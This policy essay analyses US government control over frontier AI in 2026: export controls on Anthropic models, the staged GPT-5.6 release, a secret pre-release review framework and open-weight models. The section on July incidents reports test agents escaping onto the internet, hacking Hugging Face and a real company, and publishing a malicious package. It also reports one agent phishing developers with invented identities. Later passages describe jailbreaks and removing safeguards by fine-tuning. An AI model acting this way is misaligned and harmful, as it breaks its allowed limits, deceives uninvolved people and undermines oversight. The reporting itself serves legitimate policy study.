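Much of this was already in place. Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI on testing before release, and it described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The penalty for breaking them was new. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work on protocols for "future models". Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that he kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. A company that stopped cooperating with CAISI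 before June risked some goodwill, but after June Anthropic risked losing its foreign customers and, if it still could not check nationality, all its other customers too.

Access through Project Glasswing also shrank. In early June, about 200 firms had access to a Mythos model through the programme. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. It was still coordinating with the government on when the other partners, domestic and foreign, could have it, although no published order required this by then. This is the clearest example of what Leicht means, because the company kept observing part of a restriction that officials had withdrawn.

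Anthropic objected to the procedure more than to the principle. It said in a statement on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Kessler described a very different process to Congress. His bureau had sent the letter without a review by other agencies, which he said such letters do not require. A licence application, by contrast, goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

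The June letter gave the Commerce Department no new legal power, since the department could have sent one before. But it showed that the department was willing to send such a letter, and a company planning a release has to take that into account even if the department never sends another.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before Anthropic's dispute was over, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the talks said officials were reacting to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities; no accident or jailbreak had prompted the request. The same person said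 officials would treat any model of that calibre the same way.

OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. The company said Sol stayed below the level it defines as critical for cybersecurity. In trials on two web browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI still accepted the limit. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent the government the names of customers and the government gave feedback on them. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.

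OpenAI behaved as though it needed the government's permission to release its model, although the law did not require it. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the green light. A White House official disputed the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies. But two weeks earlier Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI itself said that it had received a green light.

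The government withdrew its restriction completely when OpenAI released the models on 9 July. It is harder to tell what control the government kept. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not name any (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Users cannot tell whether officials asked for a better filter or for something that made the product worse. Altman called government testing good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next round to go much more smoothly, although OpenAI had said that it did not want such a process to become permanent.

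Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration who now criticises it, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime, with no consistent rules, since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a licensing regime by the back door. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) similarly concluded that companies, with the Fable shutdown fresh in their minds, had to keep the government happy whatever the executive order said about voluntary cooperation.

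The timing only partly supports the idea that the June order to Anthropic frightened OpenAI enough for a request to suffice in July. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic turned its models off, so it might have agreed to a delay anyway. But the two episodes were not independent, and counting them as two separate increases in government control would exaggerate how often scares have had that effect.

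### The incidents of July

Until July, officials had worried about what customers might do with a powerful model. That month, models attacked outside organisations without any customer's involvement. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. Fatimah (2026) recounts in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities in a closed environment with limited internet access. The models escaped onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for help with the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released twelve days earlier after CAISI's tests. Another was more capable and not yet public.

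Anthropic's three cases became public at the end of the month. Its engineers had left internet access open by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 was instructed to attack a fictional company, could not find it, and compromised the website of a real company with the same name, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, mistakenly treating this as part of a simulation, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. The third case involved an unreleased research model.

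On 28 July, monitors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, noticed data leaving a test system. The institute contained the problem within an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs of the test. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reported that it found 19 unauthorised acts across ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project and used invented identities to deceive its developers, who had nothing to do with the test. The institute had deliberately switched off the models' safety classifiers and allowed the models onto the internet, which members of the public cannot do. It asked readers to interpret the results with caution and accepted that its design choices had contributed to them.

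These were the most serious incidents of the summer, and they came from the two companies that the government had just been supervising. A White House official said on 23 July that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation. That was a milder response than we would expect if every shock increased government control, since these incidents should then have produced the harshest reaction of the year. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported a stronger response in Congress, where members of both parties proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent audits. Senator Mark Warner had proposed compulsory testing by the NSA before OpenAI disclosed its incident.

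Mitchell's *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (2026) reports that President Trump answered a reporter's question by saying "We're looking at controls," but worried in the same answer that restrictions might let China take the lead. He had unusual political support for acting. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had signed a petition for ways to "buy time" to deal with new risks.

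Yet in August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was still telling a security conference that the administration had tried to keep its June order from being regulatory, according to CyberScoop (2026). He also wanted American open-source AI to become a technology of choice worldwide. By then, the White House had left open models out of its voluntary security testing, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

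The response may have been mild partly because the available tools did not fit the problem. Export controls keep a model away from foreigners and delayed releases keep it away from customers, but neither would have stopped a company from losing control of a model during its own tests. The UK institute similarly warned that harm can come from agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models. To prevent a repeat, the government would have to supervise work inside the laboratories, a much larger step than asking for a say in launches. A government determined to expand its control could have used these incidents to do so.

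### The accord of September and the October subpoenas

When Leicht wrote, he could still expect a harsh government reaction later. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached US government websites. By his argument, security officials should have the least patience with incidents like this, which affect the government itself. But on 29 September the White House responded with an executive order and a voluntary accord under which the companies police themselves. The accord has no sanctions for companies that break it.

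The accord was weaker than the terms Anthropic accepted in June. The White House attached no threat to it, whereas Lutnick had attached one to Anthropic's promises.

Leicht has a partial defence, because he noticed in August that the White House was pursuing a self-regulatory organisation for the industry and took this as a sign of the reluctance he sees in many officials. The accord confirms his judgment of their motives. It also weakens his forecast, because officials who want to hand regulation back to the industry will not take more control after every scare.

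While the companies policed themselves, the federal government was also investigating them. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission had opened its inquiry in the summer and wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

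A subpoena is compulsory, which makes it stronger than anything in the accord. But the FTC is using an old power over unfair and deceptive business practices, and it is a civilian regulator with no national security role. A subpoena lets the FTC find out what a company did but gives it no say over the next release. The inquiry could still unintentionally give the accord some force. A company that breaks a public safety promise may have deceived its customers, and the FTC can pursue deception even where the White House has provided no penalty.

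### Ratchet, oscillation or rival agencies?

| Episode | Trigger | First government action | What officials withdrew | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to June | Plan to add about 70 organisations | Private objection | Apparently the objection, since about 150 joined | Consultation about new partners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Licence requirement for all foreign access | The whole requirement, in two steps | Anthropic's commitments and a threat to reimpose |
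| GPT-5.6, June to July | Abilities close to those of Mythos | Request for a limited release | The limit, after 13 days | Undisclosed changes and an expectation of talks before launch |
| Test incidents, July | Models attacked outside organisations | Monitoring and talk of controls | Nothing | Bills in Congress, but no new restriction by early August |
| Government websites, September | OpenAI's agents reached them | Voluntary accord | Nothing | Promises without sanctions |

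The June export controls fit Leicht's description closely: the government issued an abrupt order and then backed down, but some control remained. GPT-5.6 fits fairly well and Project Glasswing only loosely. The two later episodes do not fit, because officials never overreached and so had nothing to retreat from. Leicht's weaker claim, that some control usually remains after a scare, holds if company promises and habits count as control, but the stronger claim that every scare adds more control does not.

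The order of events also fits Leicht's argument poorly. The government responded most forcefully in June, to a jailbreak that Anthropic says exposed nothing new, and less forcefully as the incidents became worse. The ratchet could still hold if officials needed less force after June because companies had learned to cooperate. That explanation fits GPT-5.6, where officials achieved by request what might otherwise have taken an order, but not the July incidents. Those happened inside the companies' own testing programmes, where officials had little control to begin with and did not take any more.

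The companies did not end up where they started, as they would have if the government had simply tightened its control in early summer and loosened it by autumn. Anthropic promised government testers early access to its future models, not only to the two in dispute. Even with a voluntary accord, every developer remembers that the Commerce Department cut foreign customers off from a leading product with a letter it prepared without consulting other agencies.

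Much of the back and forth makes more sense as the work of agencies with different aims. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The White House at first agreed with the blacklisting. Then Mythos appeared and agencies across the government wanted it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 29 April. So in the same week that the White House objected to new Glasswing partners because they might slow the government's access, it was drafting a way for agencies to get round the Pentagon's decision. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the model throughout.

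The same thing happened on a smaller scale all summer. The Commerce Department sent its June letter ten days after the president signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing. Lutnick wanted assurance that the government had approved GPT-5.6, and the White House then denied that approval existed. By October the FTC was demanding documents from the companies, even though the White House was relying on their promises.

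Leicht predicts that "different parts of the U.S. government" will each introduce restrictions for their own reasons, and that these restrictions will add up. He accounts less well for parts of the government that push against restrictions, as several did in 2026. Even after a model misbehaved, the president still worried about falling behind China, the cyber director still wanted American models to spread, and officials in many departments still wanted better tools for themselves.

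On this evidence, rivalry between agencies describes 2026 better than a ratchet does, although the rivalry left the government with one lasting gain. Developers of the strongest models now have good reason to talk to officials before a launch, mainly because of what happened in June. That is one clear increase in government control, and perhaps a slight one before it, in about six months under a single administration. The gain also depends mostly on companies believing that the Commerce Department would send another such letter, and they have some reason to doubt this when the department stays quiet through worse incidents.

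## Could the voluntary review of new models become a licence?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets a procedure for the talks that developers now hold with officials before launching a model. Trump ruled out requiring a licence to release a model, but Leicht expects the procedure to work like a licence requirement anyway, because officials who see a model before its release can delay the release without forbidding it.

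### What the order provides

Much of the Federal Register text concerns defending government and private networks against hackers who use AI. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, lead the work on it. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a covered frontier model. The director must consult CISA and two White House advisers but does not need their agreement. Officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reported an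 objection from Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, that a company can refuse to take part but "can't decline the label".

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered. The developer and the government then choose together which "other trusted partners" will get the model after the government has reviewed it for up to 30 days. These partners get it early so they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

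The 30 days in the order end when the trusted partners get the model. Press reports often described them as a wait before public release, but the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners get access. This is worse for a company in a hurry, because it could spend a month with the government and another two with the partners without anyone departing from the order's text.

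The clause on licensing is also narrow, covering only Section 3. Trump wrote that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could impose export controls on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer whose review lasted 50 days could not sue for breach of the 30-day limit.

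The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model and provides no new money for the work. Major developers might decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Developers that take part may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and the government would then hold sensitive details that foreign hackers would like to steal.

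### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives around him. That draft let companies share a model up to 90 days before release. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he cancelled the event a few hours beforehand, after speaking to Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. One source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation". Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

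The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies then told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. It credits the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with reviving the order, working with Bessent and Cairncross. Trump approved the new text on the evening of 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

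Leicht says that Sacks, for all his noise, won only a marginal delay and a shorter review. WIRED's sources broadly agree, describing few substantive changes beyond the cut from 90 days to 30. But a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said Sacks had also made sure the framework was voluntary, when others wanted it compulsory, and that it covered only advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the clause against licensing.

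The accounts conflict on how much of this was new. Axios had also described the testing programme in the May draft as voluntary, so Sacks may have defended a feature that was already there. But Senator Warner told Bessent at a hearing on 3 June that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary" about the industry's part in cybersecurity. Bessent replied that the only change was a tighter deadline for setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). His reply is hard to reconcile with Sacks's public claim the day before that the shorter review was a "game changer".

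Even on the narrowest account, Leicht understates what Sacks got. Fable 5 was released only 84 days before the date on its successor's system card, so a 90-day review of each model would have lasted longer than the gap between them. Sacks argued that with a 30-day window companies could comply without delaying new models at all. This is true if they hand over a model while they are still finishing it, but less so if the government wants the final version.

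Leicht's claim that small banks drew Bessent into AI policy is also only partly right. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that financial institutions warned of threats to critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems through which banks pay each other. One of these systems, Fedwire, moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives could not carry all of its traffic. In April Bessent and the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, met the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos.

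Small banks shaped part of the order's text. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* explains that they worried about defending themselves against Mythos while large banks got an early look at it, and that their trade association lobbied the administration. The order names community banks among those that agencies should help to get better tools. According to the reporting, though, bigger institutions contributed at least as much to Bessent's alarm.

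Leicht describes officials who "would rather not have this job", which fits Bessent poorly. Bessent called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy". *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes him taking an outsize role in the drafting, complaining that Cairncross was too slow and disagreeing with him over who was responsible for what. Leicht is right that a worried cabinet member can outlast a loud critic. But his hope of moving the work to outside bodies depends on officials being glad to give it up, and Bessent was competing for more of it.

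### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete and had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. But it may not have been quite finished. Fortune (2026) described the text at the meeting as the current draft, and Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting.

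Outsiders know the contents only through anonymous people whom officials had briefed. These people told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, so open models fall outside the framework. This definition looks wider than the order, which refers only to cyber capabilities, because a model that helped someone make a pathogen would also be a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

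During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of everyone who used them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. It probably meant government employees, because the order requires protection against insider risk and theft of intellectual property while the government has access, and limits on federal staff would help provide it. Nolan took it to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop using their model while the government examined it. Such a restriction would be a big step, because it would give officials some control over a company's internal use of AI, which is where the July incidents began.

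Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. It remained unclear how they would choose the trusted partners or whether a foreign government could be one. In May a source had raised the question of whether the review would stop companies from sharing new models with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

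The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an enemy could learn what the government fears. It's harder to see why the time limits, the list of responsible officials or the method for choosing partners should be secret.

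People who otherwise disagree about regulation asked for the review framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only the companies can read it. Five Democratic senators asked what standards officials were using to judge models. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favours the largest developers. Smaller companies and open-model developers had mostly been absent from the briefings, so they had to guess at rules that their biggest competitors had helped to write.

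The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News, or on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote about it for Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who has access to it. It was apparently still unpublished in early December.

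### How a delay could work as a veto

Early access gives officials what Leicht calls an "option of intervention". Before 2026, officials usually found out about a new model when everyone else did, and if they disliked it, their only remedy was to take it off the market. Officials who have the model a month early can ask for another test or, in Leicht's example, call the company back "on Monday instead of Friday".

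In a hypothetical release, a company has a closed model ready on day 0. It plans to give the model to trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 44.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0, Monday | The company gives the government its nearly finished model. |
| 4, Friday | The NSA tells the company that the model is covered, but not how it scored. |
| 18, Friday | Testers report that the model completed part of a simulated attack on a power grid. They want a second round of tests with the safeguards off. |
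| 25, Friday | The company asks whether it can keep to its schedule. An official promises to call after the weekend. |
| 28, Monday | The official has no objection in principle, but would prefer the company to wait for the second round. |
| 30, Wednesday | The review period ends. The company waits. |
| 38, Thursday | The second round finds nothing serious. Officials now have doubts about two foreign companies on the list of partners. |
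| 45, Thursday | The partners get the model, without the two foreign companies. |
| 59, Thursday | The company releases the model to the public, 15 days late. |

Officials changed both the date and the list of customers, though nobody refused permission and there is no written decision for the company to challenge.

The order did not oblige the company to wait after day 30. Whether waiting made sense depends on what the company thought would happen otherwise. The June export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Suppose that the company loses the same amount of sales every day its model is unavailable, and that it sees a probability *p* of a similar shutdown if it goes ahead against officials' wishes. Going ahead then costs it 19*p* days of sales on average, so waiting *d* days costs less only if *p* is greater than *d*/19.

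The whole 15-day delay is worth accepting only if *p* is above 79%. Few companies would think a shutdown that likely, so one that knew the full delay in advance should probably go ahead without waiting. But on day 28 the official asked for only eight days, which are worth accepting if *p* is above 42%. The dispute over partners added another seven, for which the threshold is 37%. For Leicht's call on Monday instead of Friday, a delay of three days, it is 16%. Officials who ask for a few days at a time can get a delay that the company would have refused if they had asked for all of it at the start.

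The calculation leaves out several reasons to wait. A company that defied the government could also lose federal contracts, the next shutdown might last longer than 19 days, and the company's own engineers might share the testers' worries. It also leaves out competition, which makes waiting less attractive because a rival that launches first may keep the customers it wins. If officials were slow with one company and quick with its rival, a two-week delay could do lasting damage. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned of this kind of favouritism. He said the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic, although he thought the order as a whole was a step in the right direction.

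A delay works as a veto only if it lasts until the model is no longer worth releasing. The system card for Fable 5's successor came out 84 days after Fable 5, so at that pace a 15-day delay would use up about 18% of a model's time as its maker's best product. That would hurt the company, but the model would still be worth releasing. To stop a release, officials would have to keep finding new questions for about three months, and the company would notice the stalling before then. Leicht's mechanism therefore usually gives officials the power to bargain over terms, and only occasionally the power to block a release.

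Two features that Axios reported make it easier for the review to delay a release. If companies submit models that are almost ready, every extra day of review is a day of lost sales, whereas engineers could finish their work during a review of an earlier version. And if several agencies share the review, any of them can raise a concern, but no one is responsible for finishing on time. Gao reported that the White House had put no single official in charge, and that Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading jointly. Leicht emphasises a different danger, that the NSA will become the centre of AI policy. But the NSA's director controls only the label, and a delay could just as well start at the Treasury.

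The government is also a customer. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency that already has a model loses little when everyone else must wait for it. Officials had already objected to Project Glasswing's expansion, partly to protect the government's own use of Mythos, and early access under the framework could give them the same reason to object to the wider release of each new model.

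### Is this already licensing?

Conner had made the full case in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the June shutdown, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the secret rules for future models together amount to de facto licensing, though he concedes that no single step does. The export controls are central to his argument because he sees them as an implicit threat behind every later request. In his view, a programme isn't voluntary if the government punishes companies that don't comply.

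OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the arrangement in similar terms, telling his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

People who usually oppose regulation agree with Conner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's AI order, which Trump had repealed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the framework a system of soft compliance, in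 which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk.

Conner also describes how a president could abuse the system. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. They could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor that the president's family had invested in. Or they could secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users. He has no evidence that any of this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But because the rules and the list of partners are secret, outsiders would struggle to find out about any such abuse.

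The administration replies that companies can refuse the review. The order sets no fine or other penalty for a developer that withholds its model. When Trump signed it, the White House said that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and in July a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order for not pretending that every model needs "a federal permission slip", though he too warned that the review could become a de facto gatekeeper. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully make the review compulsory without statutory authority, which the order does not cite, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

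The reply is correct about the law, but it doesn't address Conner's argument, which is about how companies behave. A court can strike down a permit requirement, but it has little basis to intervene when an official has only asked a company to wait. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions who said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

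Still, Conner's own argument suggests that the order is not the main source of the government's power, since the threat of export controls would remain even if Trump repealed the order. The order adds a regular occasion for officials to make requests, a month or more before each launch. Companies that would have dealt with the government only after an accident now deal with it over every new product.

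The order also gives a developer that completes the 30-day review no protection comparable to that of an ordinary licence. A company applying for a licence can usually read the criteria beforehand, gets a written decision and can appeal against it. Once it has the licence, it may go ahead. After the 30-day review, the Commerce Department could still send the developer an export letter the next morning. Companies therefore bear some of the burden of licensing with little of the security, which may be why Anthropic has asked for a statutory process in which the government could openly block a release.

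It is hard to tell how far the arrangement has worked like a licence since August. In the best-documented delay, OpenAI itself held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). This counts somewhat against Leicht, who expects the security state to cause the delays. It also means that a late release is not in itself evidence of official pressure.

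The timing of Anthropic's autumn models is only weak evidence, but it does not suggest that officials dragged out the release. If Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on the date of their system card, 1 September, a full 30-day review would have had to begin by 2 August, two days before the White House took the wider group of companies through the framework. Officials either started early, perhaps because Anthropic had promised them access in June, or took less than the full 30 days.

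A developer's refusal to submit a model would be more useful evidence. If a developer released a covered model without submitting it and the government did nothing, the programme would have proved voluntary in practice. If the government responded with an export letter, Conner would be right. Companies have strong reasons not to test this, and only the officials and the company involved would know about a quiet delay during a review.

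## What would a security-minded government do about open models?

The White House left open models out of its review framework, but Leicht expects them to cause the first serious conflict between AI companies and the security services. A review before release gives officials some influence because the company can still add a safeguard, cut off a customer or turn the model off afterwards. A developer loses that control as soon as it publishes a model's weights.

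### Why safeguards fail on open models

Officials accepted Fable 5 because of classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers. In August, Leicht said on the ChinaTalk podcast that governments tolerate dangerous abilities in a model only if somebody can control who uses them.

People who download a model's weights can leave the classifier out. A developer can also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on examples they choose. This works because refusal training changes how a model responds but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026)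 puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading open model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Some attackers won't need to retrain an open model to get past its safeguards. In August the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) announced GLM-5.3, an open model that is unusually good at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model so far.

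Open models are also catching up. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged GLM-5.3 comparable to it at building complete attacks without human help. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result the firm had seen from an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

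Leicht described what this means for defenders in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He was discussing whether American allies should build an open model that stays four months behind the frontier. Such a model would put the Americans "on a clock", he said, because every dangerous ability they developed would reach terrorists and hostile states four months later. By releasing open models, Chinese companies have now put the Americans under much the same time pressure.

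Leicht had no example of harm from widely available models when he published his essay, but he may have one now. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is the kind of incident Leicht predicted, although a skilled attacker might have breached the banks with older tools.

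Leicht uses open models to show how officials will reason, though he says his essay isn't really about them. Someone who asks what stops people from training out an open model's guardrails will soon ask about distillation, jailbreaks and theft, which can all put a closed model's abilities in the wrong hands. They are not equally serious. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak that Amazon found in June by training a new classifier. It could do nothing comparable about stolen weights, because the thief would have the equivalent of an open model.

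### Procurement, hosting and the Chinese label

Leicht expects the government to begin with the quieter pressure of his mid game rather than an outright ban. It would act through procurement rules, cloud companies and talk of risk, and use the models' Chinese origin as a justification.

In July, restrictions on open models looked likely. The White House was debating how to respond to advanced Chinese models, and Tom's Hardware reported that Washington was weighing a ban. But the framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August covered only closed models. According to Axios, it also stated that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once released. That counts against Leicht's argument, since officials had an obvious opportunity to tighten control and did not take it. However, the disclaimer does not limit what officials can do under other powers, or stop them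 from pressuring an American developer before it releases a model.

Most of the visible pressure has come from Congress. In April the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In their joint report of 20 November, they compare the models to Huawei network equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs argue that models will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

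The report makes 12 nonbinding recommendations, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairs also recommend an "AI bill of materials" showing which models a product contains. Some government departments had already banned DeepSeek for their own staff, but private companies remained free to use Chinese models, according to a CNBC story relayed by Slashdot.

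So Leicht was right about procurement and about how useful the Chinese label would be. His forecast about cloud companies is harder to check, since private pressure would leave little trace. The House investigation directed its public pressure at companies that use the models.

Leicht did not foresee how far American officials would separate Chinese models from open ones. The chairs who want to keep Chinese models out of federal work also want an American open-model initiative. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants American open models in use worldwide. Leicht's argument about control applies equally to American open models, because a terrorist can download those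 too. So far, politicians have worried more about dependence on China, but security officials will eventually object to powerful American open models as well if he is right about how they think.

Barring Chinese models from federal work might reduce that dependence, and would keep any hidden flaws in the models away from government data. It would do nothing about an attacker like the one in South Korea, who was not a federal contractor. A government worried mainly about misuse would have to consider other measures, most of which do little about attackers who already have the weights.

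| Measure | Effect on American users | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Chinese models from federal work | Contractors must switch models | None |
| Press cloud companies not to host them | Firms lose the easiest way to run them | Must find other chips or a foreign host |
| Review American open models before release | Later releases, perhaps weaker models | Little, if a Chinese model is as good |
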